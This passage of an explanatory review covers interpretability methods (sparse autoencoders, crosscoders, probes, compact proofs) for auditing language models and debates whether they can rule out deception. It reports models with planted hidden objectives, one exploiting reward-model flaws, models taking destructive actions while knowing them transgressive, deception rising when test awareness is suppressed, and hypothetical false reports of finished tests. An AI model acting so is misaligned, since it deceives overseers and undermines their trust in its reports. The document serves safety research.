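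The audit of Claude Mythos Preview in April used a dictionary trained on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that part of the model's card, the researchers used gradient-based attribution to pick out the latents that mattered for a behaviour. These had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". A companion summary, *Section 4b*, describes the more routine use of latents for deception, cheating on tasks and test awareness to flag training transcripts for review. The audit also used a tool that puts activations into words.

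Later cards have similar findings, but it is less clear which tools produced them. For Claude Opus 4.7, allthings.how reports that suppressing test awareness increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in earlier models. In the June card *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic cites "interpretability analyses" as evidence that Mythos 5 knows some of its destructive actions are transgressive while it takes them. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, though this has had only modest effects on the model's behaviour so far. Sparse autoencoders, linear probes and several other methods could produce results like these.

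In all of these audits, Anthropic used latents to investigate particular suspicions rather than to go through an inventory. Its conclusions therefore describe what the tests found, which doesn't require a complete list of features. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties".

### Listing only what differs between two models

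When training changes a model a lot, a dictionary made for the old version may not fit the new one. A crosscoder trained on both versions avoids this problem. If a latent's vector is long in the new version and close to zero in the old one, the feature appears to be new.

The resulting list is short enough to read because it leaves out everything the two versions share. It is useful for finding what training changed, but much less useful for showing that a model is safe, because it would omit any mechanism for deception that already existed in the old version.

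Some entries that look new may also be errors. Wu and Che cite 2025 work by Minder and others in which the L1 penalty created misleading differences between models. Shrinkage can cause such differences. With λ = 0.5, it reduces a feature's strength from 2 to 1.75 in the new version and from 0.2 to 0 in the old one, so the feature appears to exist only in the new version.

The L1 penalty can also split a shared feature in two. One latent of strength f that serves both versions has a penalty of λf(‖d_old‖ + ‖d_new‖). Two separate latents, one for each version, have penalties of λf‖d_old‖ and λf‖d_new‖, which add up to the same amount, so the penalty does not favor the single latent. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents, and a split feature counts as two. Wu and Che used BatchTopK for their reference atlas partly because of these errors.

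The researchers compare a fifth model with their atlas, a dictionary shared by a panel of four models. They train a second dictionary on whatever the atlas can't reconstruct in the fifth model, to find what is unusual about that model.

To test this, they used small amounts of extra training to give a Mistral model and a Qwen model three hidden objectives: promoting an invented dessert brand, arguing for Ptolemy's theory of planetary motion, and working the Flying Spaghetti Monster into answers. They ranked the second dictionary's latents by how much more active they were when the model showed the planted behaviour than when it didn't. In all six runs, three for each model, a latent for the planted objective came first. Subtracting the six top-ranked directions reduced the behaviour from 100% of the test answers to none, though it could also make the answers generic.

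For Mistral, the researchers also trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder and a crosscoder. The best relevant latent ranked 12th in the sparse autoencoder and ninth in the crosscoder. The atlas did better, but anybody who read the top 20 from any of the three methods would have found the objective. The researchers already had prompts that brought out the hidden behaviour, and finding such prompts would be the harder part of a real audit.

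Wu and Che also examined the Qwen model without planting anything. They found a group of latents for restricting rights in the name of public order. Subtracting the corresponding direction reduced the share of social-issue answers with a law-and-order framing from 100% to 42% and didn't affect answers to 100 prompts on unrelated subjects. Before the subtraction, every social-issue prompt they tested produced that framing, so they couldn't compare prompts that produced it with prompts that didn't.

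Anything all four panel models share counts as normal. If they all mislead users in the same way, the atlas will probably have latents for that behavior, and the second dictionary won't flag it as unusual. This is why Wu and Che describe their findings as relative to the panel.

### A search without knowing the answer

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test, because the searchers, unlike the researchers who planted the dessert brand, did not know what they were looking for.

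The hidden objective concerned reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers trained a model on descriptions of supposed flaws in reward models, such as a preference for certain irrelevant details, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model also began to exploit flaws it had seen only in the descriptions. It had apparently learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

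Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. Three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to expose unusual behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send prompts to the model and read its answers, did not find the objective.

This is good evidence that people can find a hidden objective when they can inspect both a model's internals and its training data. It is weaker evidence of what sparse autoencoders contributed, because the successful teams had several tools and could use findings from one to guide another. For example, a latent that suggests an interest in reward models is much more useful to someone who can then search the training data for that phrase.

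The teams also knew they were playing an auditing game, so they had good reason to keep looking until they found something. The auditors of an ordinary model don't know whether there is anything to find. If they find nothing, they can't tell whether the model is safe or they stopped too early.

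## Deciding when a simpler method does better

Auditors who can already name what they are looking for may not need a catalogue. To find out whether a user wants help with something harmful, for example, they can train a detector on harmful requests or ask a language model. In early 2025, three research groups compared such methods with sparse autoencoders, and the simpler methods usually did better. These results matter for enumerative safety because they suggest what the autoencoders' dictionaries miss. They also raise the question of whether a catalogue is still the best way to find concepts that nobody can name in advance.

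### How to make the comparison fair

The simplest detector is the difference between two averages:

w = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it)

A new activation's score is its dot product with w. A linear probe also uses a single direction, but training adjusts that direction to separate the labelled examples as well as possible. In prompting, a language model reads the text and judges whether it contains the concept, and the method doesn't use activations. All three approaches can also steer a model, which prompting does by telling the model what to write about.

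In a fair comparison, every method gets the same labelled examples and the same amount of tuning, and methods that read activations use the same layer. Researchers who try many dictionaries and report the best test score will sometimes beat a probe by luck, so they should choose the dictionary using separate validation examples. The test set should contain a different kind of text from the training set, because a detector can do well on familiar text by picking up something irrelevant, such as punctuation. Researchers usually leave out the compute used to train the dictionary, which favours the sparse autoencoder.

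Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, built these rules into a test they call the "quiver of arrows". For each task, they used validation data to pick the best of five standard kinds of classifier and recorded its test score. Then they repeated the procedure with classifiers trained on latents added to the options. If latents offer something the standard methods lack, the test score should go up.

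They also showed how a weak baseline can mislead. When every classifier read only the last token of a prompt, latents beat the baseline on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the latents could use the whole prompt, but fell to 8.7% once the baseline could too. In a follow-up post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers describe this as a pattern, in which promising results for sparse autoencoders disappeared whenever they looked hard for a strong baseline.

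Most of these studies report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen example with the concept gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

### Detecting harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the best-known negative result in March 2025. They expected a probe limited to a few latents to do especially well on unfamiliar examples, because it should have to rely on the main concept. An ordinary probe can combine thousands of small patterns, some of them accidental.

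The task was to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, even when the prompt included a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around the model's safety training. The researchers trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training. They also included harmless requests that look harmful, such as putting a dangerous-sounding text into capital letters.

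The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and over 0.999 on new ones. A probe on the best single latent couldn't fit even the training data. Probes on five to 20 latents came close to the linear probe on familiar prompts but did noticeably worse on new ones. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Fine-tuning the dictionary on chat data closed only about half the gap with the linear probe.

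They also trained a linear probe on the dictionary's reconstructions of the activations. Its AUROC was only 0.002 lower than the ordinary probe's on familiar test prompts, but 0.048 lower on new ones. The ordinary probe ranked fewer than one in 1,000 pairs of new prompts in the wrong order, while the probe on reconstructions got about one in 20 wrong. So the dictionary fails to reconstruct some of the information that helps a probe generalise.

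Latents could hardly have beaten the linear probe on this task, because the probe's performance left almost no room for improvement. The sparse autoencoder had also helped the researchers find a flaw in the probe's training data. Early on, a latent for question marks was one of the best at separating the two training sets, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers corrected this and other formatting differences before running the comparison. Otherwise, the probe would probably have learned these differences and done worse on new prompts.

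The team then lowered the priority of fundamental research on sparse autoencoders and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. It based this on its own result and other groups' negative results on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. It kept using sparse autoencoders as a tool, particularly to investigate unexplained behaviour. Smith and colleagues also cite work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes beat latents at detecting deceptive behaviour, the concept of most interest to enumerative safety.

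### Scarce, unbalanced and mislabelled data

One task might have happened to suit probes, so Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether one sentence implies another. They used public dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes and fitted a classifier to them.

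The experiments focused on difficult conditions, where a list of ready-made concepts should help most. For instance, someone with only ten labelled examples might do better choosing among meaningful latents than fitting thousands of arbitrary coordinates.

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Effect of using latents |
|---|---|---|
| Ample data | up to 1,024 training examples, balanced classes | chosen for 14 of 113 tasks, with slightly worse results on average |
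| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | no average improvement |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples contain the concept | no average improvement |
| Label noise | up to half of the training labels corrupted | no average improvement over logistic regression |
| Distribution shift | eight tasks with changed language, names or difficulty | usually worse than logistic regression |

Logistic regression is the standard way to train a linear probe. The last two comparisons used it alone, because the validation data no longer resembled the test data and so couldn't guide the choice of method.

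An accurate label can still mislead under distribution shift. A latent labelled "mentions of living rooms" detected that phrase in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC was only 0.64 on French translations, and it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. The label doesn't indicate this limit, and other latents, like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, do fire in several languages. A safety catalogue could have the same problem if its "deception" latent worked only in English.

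The researchers also checked whether irrelevant latents caused the drop in performance on shifted data. For each of three tasks, a language model ranked eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were. On two of the tasks, keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.02 and 0.05, much less than the shift had lowered it. Newer autoencoder designs, up to the Matryoshka design of December 2024, did not produce a statistically significant improvement either.

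### AxBench and the quality of labels

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering together. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers across two Gemma 2 models, taken from Neuronpedia's automatically generated descriptions of the latents. For each concept, the methods that needed labels got 144 examples, half with the concept and half without. The test set added harder cases, in which a related word has a different meaning. For a concept about bridges, such a case might mention the card game.

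For steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on fluency, relevance to the user's request and use of the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a fluent answer that ignores the request scores zero.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
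| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA, an inexpensive form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |

Choosing a latent with labelled examples instead of by its description closes nine-tenths of the gap in detection between the dictionary and the difference of means. So in most cases the dictionary had a fairly good latent for the concept, but searching by description picked out a different one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the poor scores partly reflect the automatic labels, which often describe single words and miss broader ideas. This result is better for the dictionary than for the catalogue, because someone searching the catalogue has only the labels to go by.

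In the detection test, counting words worked almost as well as reading the model's activations, so many of these concepts were easy to spot from vocabulary. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the training examples that contained the concept, while the Gemma models wrote the ones that didn't, so a detector trained on them could partly learn to tell the Gemma models' writing from GPT-4o-mini's. The harder test cases limit this problem because GPT-4o-mini wrote those too.

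The methods ranked differently on steering. The linear probe was one of the best detectors but steered worse than the latents, so a direction that detects a concept doesn't necessarily produce it. Prompting did best by a wide margin, which isn't surprising, because developers train these models to follow instructions. It is the better choice for anyone who just wants a model to write about bridges. But auditors mostly steer to find out what a direction does inside the model, and they can't learn that from a prompt.

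### Results from 2026

Later work has partly reversed the steering result. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic descriptions with tags that Stack Exchange users had given their own posts, such as "baseball". They ran posts from 11 forums through Gemma 2 9B, matched latents to the tags, and chose a separate steering strength for each latent. On several forums, latents then steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but overall they still did less well than prompting.

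Jørgensen and Hansen selected latents mainly by when they fire, yet steering with them usually produced the concept. This is good evidence that some latents have the effects their labels suggest. But the pipeline kept at most the 50 best matches between latents and tags, so the result doesn't show how often a dictionary has a good latent for a concept someone picks beforehand. The comparison with LoRA is also loose, because the LoRA scores come from AxBench's own concepts. Prompting scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags than on AxBench's concepts, so LoRA might have too.

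In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue that superposition should eventually cause linear probes to fail as well. In the pentagon example, a probe for feature 1 would correctly classify all inputs with one active feature but would miss feature 1 when feature 3 was also active.

In two dimensions a nonlinear method would fail too, but with more dimensions it can succeed where a linear one can't. If a model has M features and k of them are active at once, the number of dimensions each needs grows roughly as follows:

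nonlinear: k ln(M/k)  linear: (k²/ln k) ln(M/k)

For a million features with 100 active, the nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions and the linear method about 20,000. A typical model has around 4,000, which is enough for the nonlinear method but not the linear one. The formulas leave out constant factors, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

Sparse autoencoders did badly, despite being nonlinear, when Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested them on new combinations of known, artificial features. Replacing the encoder with a slow search for the best latents on each input didn't fix this, because the dictionary's directions were wrong. With the true directions, the same search recovered the features almost perfectly. On real activations from Pythia-70M, the search with a better dictionary was the only unsupervised method that beat ordinary probing. However, the methods that learned better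 dictionaries at small scale failed when there were many features.

### What a defeat implies about the dictionary

A probe can use any direction, while a single latent is limited to one from a fixed set. Even a dictionary of the model's true features could therefore do worse than a probe on a concept that matters to people but isn't a single feature in the model. Smith and colleagues consider this a possible explanation for their result, since "harmful intent" depends partly on the judgement of whoever labels the examples. A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses. So a probe's better performance doesn't by itself prove that the dictionary is missing a feature, but further tests can narrow down the cause.

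| Further test | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the latent with labelled examples instead of by its description | detection improves greatly | the dictionary has a suitable latent, but its label is wrong or too vague |
| Train a classifier on a small group of latents | it matches the full probe, even on new kinds of text | the concept is spread over several entries |
| Train a linear probe on the reconstruction | it does worse than on the original activation | the dictionary has lost relevant information |
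| Try the latent on translations and unusual cases | it fires on only some of them | the latent is narrower than its label, or another latent has absorbed the rest |
| Try the linear probe on the same cases | it also fails | the probe learned something other than the concept |

The evidence suggests that the concept of harmful intent was spread over several latents and that the dictionary had also lost information that mattered on new prompts. In AxBench, bad labels explain most of the gap in detection. A search through a safety catalogue could fail in any of these ways. Better labelling would fix AxBench's main problem, but it would not recover information the dictionary had lost.

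### Finding concepts nobody has named

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), three of whom later proposed the theory of atomic features, give the most useful reply to these results in *Position*. They point out that in every negative result, somebody specified the concept first and then used the dictionary to detect, produce or remove it. They argue that sparse autoencoders are better suited to questions whose answer is a concept, such as what makes people click on a headline. Such a concept is "unknown" only in the sense that nobody knows beforehand that it is the answer, and it may otherwise be familiar.

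The main example is a method by Movva and others for generating hypotheses. The researchers train a sparse autoencoder on embeddings of headlines, find latents whose activity predicts the number of clicks, and have a language model describe them. Each description becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or asking a language model directly, and human raters found them more helpful.

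Other researchers have used the same approach to analyse datasets. One group looked for latents that distinguish the writing of two models and found that the larger one was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts. Another group examined the human preferences that developers use to train chatbots and found that raters often favoured toxic responses.

Sparse autoencoders and similar methods can also uncover unexpected processes inside a model. Researchers at Anthropic used a close relative of the sparse autoencoder to study a model writing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and interventions confirmed this. A probe for "rabbit" might also have detected the plan, but someone would have had to think of training one.

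Peng and colleagues explain why a faulty latent does less harm when researchers use it to discover concepts than when they use it to detect them. Once a latent has suggested a concept, researchers can label the data for that concept directly and no longer need the latent. If the latent fired on only half of the headlines expressing surprise, the final test would still use all of them, whereas in detection the missed half would count as errors.

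Sparse autoencoders have a limited advantage over simpler methods. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a latent for ungrammatical text often didn't match the labels in a well-known grammar dataset, and found that about a quarter of the labels seemed to be wrong. But the predictions of a linear probe trained on the same dataset conflicted with many of the same labels. Researchers can also find unexpected patterns with a probe by looking at which other texts it responds to most. However, a probe can't easily separate several patterns, because it combines them all into one direction.

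Enumerative safety requires more than the ability to discover unknown features. Finding some useful features is enough for discovery, but a claim that a model has no dangerous mechanism fails if the search misses one. Suppose a model has 20 features relevant to deceiving its users, and each has a 60% chance of having a usable latent, the rate for London boroughs in the largest Sonnet dictionary. If these chances are independent, a search is almost certain to find at least one of the features, but the chance that all 20 have latents is 0.6²⁰, or about one in 27,000. Even if each feature had a 95% chance, the chance for all 20 would be only 36%.

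Labelling new data makes discovery reliable because it can show that a suggested concept was wrong, but it can't reveal a concept that no latent suggested. There is also no reason to expect dictionaries to cover unknown concepts better than known ones, which are probably more common in the training text. The reply therefore supports using sparse autoencoders to look for problems, which is valuable, but not to certify that there are none.

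### Choosing a method

The choice depends on whether someone can name the concept, what labelled data they have and how much harm a missed case would do. A probe takes very little compute to run alongside a model, since it needs only one dot product per token, while prompting requires a language model to read every text.

| Question | Labels available | Cost of a miss | Method to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
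| Does this conversation contain a named danger? | examples with and without it | high | a linear probe, tested on new kinds of example and backed up by a second detector |
| Does this text contain a concept that is easy to describe? | few or none | moderate | prompting a language model, or having one write examples for a probe |
| How can we make the model write about a subject? | none needed | low | prompting, then fine-tuning |
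| Why does the model behave strangely? | examples of the behaviour, but no named cause | low, since other leads may turn up | a sparse autoencoder, then interventions on the latents it suggests |
| What predicts an outcome in a large set of texts? | the outcome for each text | low | a sparse autoencoder on embeddings, then direct labelling of the concepts it suggests |
| Does the model lack every mechanism of a certain kind? | none for unfamiliar mechanisms | very high | none of these methods is sufficient; a sparse autoencoder can find examples but can't rule out others |

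## Arguing from a catalogue to a claim about behaviour

Suppose researchers have a finished catalogue and want to use it to show that a model will never claim to have run tests that it didn't run. The catalogue describes directions in the model's activations, while the claim is about what the model writes on any input it might receive. To infer the claim from the catalogue, researchers need several further premises, and current evidence contradicts some of them.

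### Five premises

If X is the behaviour to rule out, the argument goes like this:

1. The catalogue has an entry for every feature that could contribute to X.
2. Every entry has the right label.
3. Researchers know how the features affect one another and the output, and no combination of them produces X.
4. The reconstruction error contains nothing that could contribute to X.
5. All of this also holds on inputs that nobody has sampled.

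If all five are true, the model will not do X.

The premise about coverage is false for current dictionaries. The largest Sonnet dictionary had no latent for about 40% of London's boroughs. The premise about the error has at least one counterexample, since Gemma's default to English is a direction that no set of latents reproduced. The premise about labels is better supported, because descriptions partly predict when latents fire, and researchers can check a few hundred of them carefully. But the argument depends on every label, including those that nobody had a reason to check.

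Researchers can measure progress on coverage, labels and error, but no test can directly establish the premise about unsampled inputs, because testing an input means sampling it. That makes this premise the weakest of the five. Templeton and colleagues wrote that their analysis would have to hold on unfamiliar inputs, especially if it was to support an "affirmative safety case", a positive argument that a model is safe. Some latents carry over to new kinds of input, like the Golden Gate Bridge latent that fires on pictures, but others don't, like the living-room latent that failed in French.

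The most promising way to support this premise is to analyse the weights, which are the same for every input. If researchers could show from the weights that no deception feature affects what the model tells its users, the conclusion would also cover inputs that nobody had tried. They would need a map of how all the features interact to show this.

### Finding one feature and finding all of them

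Suppose a mechanism for misleading users relies on five features, and each has a 60% chance of being in the catalogue, independently of the others. An auditor needs only one of them as a lead to detect the mechanism. The chance that the catalogue contains at least one is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%.

Excluding the mechanism is much harder. Even an honest model has features related to deception, so the auditor can't just check that none exist. The auditor has to trace all five and show that none of them affects what the model tells its users. A single missing feature could be the one that does. The chance that the catalogue has all five is 0.6⁵, or 8%. To raise this to 95%, each feature would need a 99% chance of having an entry.

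Independence is probably the wrong assumption, because dictionaries tend to learn common features first and miss rare ones together. In every row of this table, the average chance for a feature is still about 60%:

| Which features the catalogue misses | Chance of at least one entry | Chance of all five |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature has a 60% chance, independently | 99% | 8% |
| The catalogue has either all five or none | 60% | 60% |
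| 61% of mechanisms use five common features (95% chance each), and the rest use five rare ones (5% each) | 70% | 47% |
| Every mechanism uses three common features (95% each) and two rare ones (7.5% each) | over 99.9% | 0.5% |

A catalogue is a worse detector when it misses features together. In the third row, the auditor has no lead in 30% of cases, compared with 1% if the omissions are independent. The higher chance that the catalogue contains all five features is less useful than it looks, because it comes almost entirely from mechanisms that use common features. For a mechanism with five rare features, the chance is about three in ten million.

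The last row may be the most realistic for deception. A model probably has common features for dishonesty in general and rare ones for particular kinds, such as false reports about finished work. The catalogue would then nearly always give the auditor a lead, but it would almost never show the whole mechanism.

Correlated omissions also make an unsuccessful search less reassuring. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has the mechanism, an honest model would have none of the mechanism's five features, and the auditor would recognise any of the five in the catalogue. If the auditor finds none, the chance falls to 0.1% if the catalogue omits each feature independently, but only to about 4% if it contains either all five or none.

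### Why a list of features is not a list of circuits

An auditor with all five features would still need to know what they are connected to. Attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens in a transformer, is part of the difficulty. An attention head compares the current token with earlier ones and copies information from those that match best. The information it copies therefore depends on pairs of features at different tokens, but a standard dictionary describes one token at a time. A model might represent "the tests failed" on an early token, but this affects its later report only if a head retrieves it. Templeton and colleagues also expect models to spread many attention features over several heads in superposition. They list this as an obstacle that would remain even if researchers could extract every feature from the activations.

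Superposition also creates unwanted connections between features. In the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, the network's task is to reproduce each feature unchanged, which requires only five connections, one from each feature to itself. But when we multiply out the network's weights, each feature also has a connection of 0.31 to each of its two neighbours and −0.81 to each of the other two. These 20 extra connections are by-products of fitting five features into two dimensions.

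Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these by-products interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They have real effects. In the pentagon, for example, they cause features 1 and 3 together to produce a false reading of feature 2. But they don't help the network with its task, and they would mostly disappear if every feature had its own neuron and training continued.

In a model with superposition, nearly every feature is likely to have some connection to nearly every other. The claim that no deception feature feeds into a given circuit, taken literally, would therefore be false of almost any such model. Researchers would have to claim instead that there is no connection apart from interference, so they need a way to distinguish interference from other connections.

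Olah and colleagues consider two main definitions of interference weights. One compares each weight with its ideal value in the larger, imaginary network where features don't overlap. The other removes a connection and measures how much worse the network performs. They trained two toy networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions from different random starts. The real weights were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. But in a more complicated network, real and interference weights overlapped in size, so researchers can't just ignore small weights. The same overlap seems to occur for the base64 latent in Anthropic's one-layer language model.

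Applying either definition to a whole large model would take too much computation. Anthropic was training transcoders with tens of millions of features in 2025, and Olah and colleagues worried that they would ultimately need billions. A billion features have 10¹⁸ possible connections, and each would have to be removed in a separate test. The researchers tried rules that need less computation, such as keeping weights that are large or often have an effect. These looked promising when judged by how much the kept weights contribute to performance. But an argument for exclusion needs every real connection, including any that rarely contributes.

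The note is informal, and its authors ask readers to treat its claims with low confidence. They suggest that interference weights "may be the fundamental bottleneck" in moving from explaining single outputs to analysing the whole model. They also think alignment researchers can probably focus on the real weights, though they aren't fully convinced.

That would be a risky assumption for a claim about the worst case. Suppose a feature has a connection of 0.02, positive or negative, to each of 100 active features of strength 1. If the signs are random, most of the effects cancel, and the total is typically about 0.02 × √100 = 0.2. A small bias can remove that. But if an adversary finds an input where all 100 effects are positive, the total is 2, twice the reading from the feature itself at strength 1.

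### Proofs about small models

A mathematical proof can cover the worst case without testing every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to use an understanding of how a model works to prove a guarantee about its accuracy. Their transformer had one layer, one attention head and no MLP. It read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and had to output the largest. They trained 151 models from different random starts, and these averaged 99.92% accuracy.

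The researchers found that the head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copies what it attends to. They used this explanation to write short calculations on the weights, with a proof that the result can never exceed the model's true accuracy. The table compares three of these proofs.

| How the proof works | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
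|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million inputs | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Separate the attention and copying steps, and check a much smaller set of cases | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation to avoid checking so many cases | 2 million | 70.2% |

Separating the steps made the calculation about four million times shorter and lowered the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Further shortcuts lowered it much more. Some short proofs with cruder limits on the unexplained weights guaranteed only about 0.0003% accuracy, although the models were almost always right.

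The guarantees shrink because a proof has to assume the worst about anything it doesn't explain. In these models, deleting the part of the attention calculation that depends on a number's position left average accuracy practically unchanged, at 99.93%. But a proof can't rely on that test and must allow for every way the leftover weights could add up to a wrong answer, just as an adversary could make 100 small interference effects add up. With more components, the possible errors compound, and the bound can become useless even when the actual errors are small. Gross and colleagues consider this a key challenge for the method, and it is a large part of why such proofs have been limited to small models.

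A proof also needs a formal definition of success. "The largest of four numbers" has one, but nobody has written one for "misleading the user". A guarantee about average accuracy is weaker than a guarantee that the model never fails. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy still allows up to about 790,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs.

Compact proofs have one advantage over the argument from a catalogue, because anything unexplained weakens the guarantee instead of being assumed harmless. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) instead favours them because they test both the accuracy and the simplicity of a mechanistic explanation. A more accurate explanation should allow a stronger guarantee, and a simpler one should allow a shorter proof.

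Even tiny models are hard to understand completely. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters as test cases for ambitious interpretability. According to 4o4 AI's summary of the release, *AlgZoo*, the largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC's own *AlgZoo* uses "understand" in a demanding sense and attributes the slow progress partly to confusion about what a full explanation would be. But it argues that models with a few hundred parameters probably need to become easy to understand before anyone can fully understand one with billions.

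### The case for and against the ambitious aim

Researchers disagree about whether complete understanding is still worth pursuing. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues thought that listing all of Sonnet's features would take more compute than training the model had. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets out the field's unsolved problems. Its co-authors included Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who became a prominent sceptic, and Tom McGrath of Goodfire, an interpretability company. In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the matter, is confident that researchers can build the necessary tools before companies widely deploy superintelligent models.

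In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, points out that developers can learn that a jailbreak exists only by finding one that works, and that the number of possible jailbreaks is huge. He suggests that if developers could look inside a model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and determine what dangerous knowledge the model has. His strongest point is that testing behaviour can't show that no jailbreaks remain. But the claim that all jailbreaks are blocked is a claim about exclusion, so it would need premises much like the five above.

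Nanda replied in May 2025 with *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He had once believed that interpretability was the only realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards, because a deceptive model can fake its answers more easily than its internal processing. He now thinks this argument holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either. Interpretability tools make errors, researchers have no known correct answers to check them against, and it's very hard to prove that nothing was missed. He therefore recommends interpretability as one of several imperfect defences. It would still be useful in that role, as long as it fails in different cases from the others.

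Nanda was less sure about what many automated researchers could do, such as inspecting every latent in detail. Such inspection would help with labels but wouldn't add features that the dictionary had missed.

In the comments on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, one reader suggested a way around the problem of missing features. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and discard the rest, including any deception circuit hidden there. They wouldn't have to show that the unknown part is harmless, but they would still need correct labels and an understanding of how the features interact. One response was that the exact strengths of the latents could carry information missing from their labels. Another was that existing explanations cover no more than 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models studied. Discarding the rest would also hurt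 performance, since GPT-4's predictions became much worse when it ran on reconstructions at just one layer.

Another reader argued that developers need to know only whether a model's level of deception is high and rising or low and falling, which "doesn't require enumerative safety". Detecting deception in this way seems much more achievable than cataloguing every feature, but it would offer little protection against a model that deceives people only in rare, high-stakes situations.

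In December 2025, Nanda's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would judge its methods by results on "proxy tasks", practical tests related to an important safety goal. One reason was that dictionaries leave a significant error that "shows no signs of going away". Another was self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensate when researchers disable one, making it harder to establish how features interact.

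The team's main example is Anthropic's attempt to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising tests. The best method used the difference between one pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not improve on it. The team considers ambitious work one bet among several and doesn't say it should stop, but thinks most additional researchers would achieve more with practical tasks.

Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), objects to judging interpretability tools by whether they improve a chosen measure. This way of judging them is a serious problem for exclusion. Researchers can score a search for a hidden objective when they planted it themselves, but this only tests how well a method finds what is there, and can't show that it has found everything in a model whose contents nobody knows. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives its own example of the risk, a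 lie detector that does well on a test by catching only explicit admissions but misses strategic deception.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also published in December 2025 by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defends the ambitious aim. It compares full understanding to using a debugger instead of guessing from a program's printed output, and argues that methods are more likely to keep working on future models if researchers know why they work. It also reports that in 2022 researchers needed over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour, while OpenAI's newer method explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the newer method does this in models trained from scratch to have sparse connections, so it hasn't shown that existing models have equally simple circuits.

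One commenter questioned whether full understanding is possible even for a single question about a model, because being certain of the answer would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates it. This is the central difficulty with enumerative safety, and the post does not fully resolve it. The best reply in the discussion is that developers who use a partial method, such as a detector, to select or train models encourage models that escape the detector. A deeper understanding could be harder to escape and could help developers correct the cause of a problem.

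The post also proposes a much stricter test than the usual label scores. Researchers would replace a model's activations with ones predicted from the written explanations and check whether the model still performs as well. This would test coverage, labels and reconstruction error together. On the strongest measures the OpenAI researcher could think of, every existing method scores "precisely zero". Even a perfect score would apply only to the tested text, so researchers would still need an argument from the weights to cover untested inputs.

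## Cataloguing neurons or written descriptions instead

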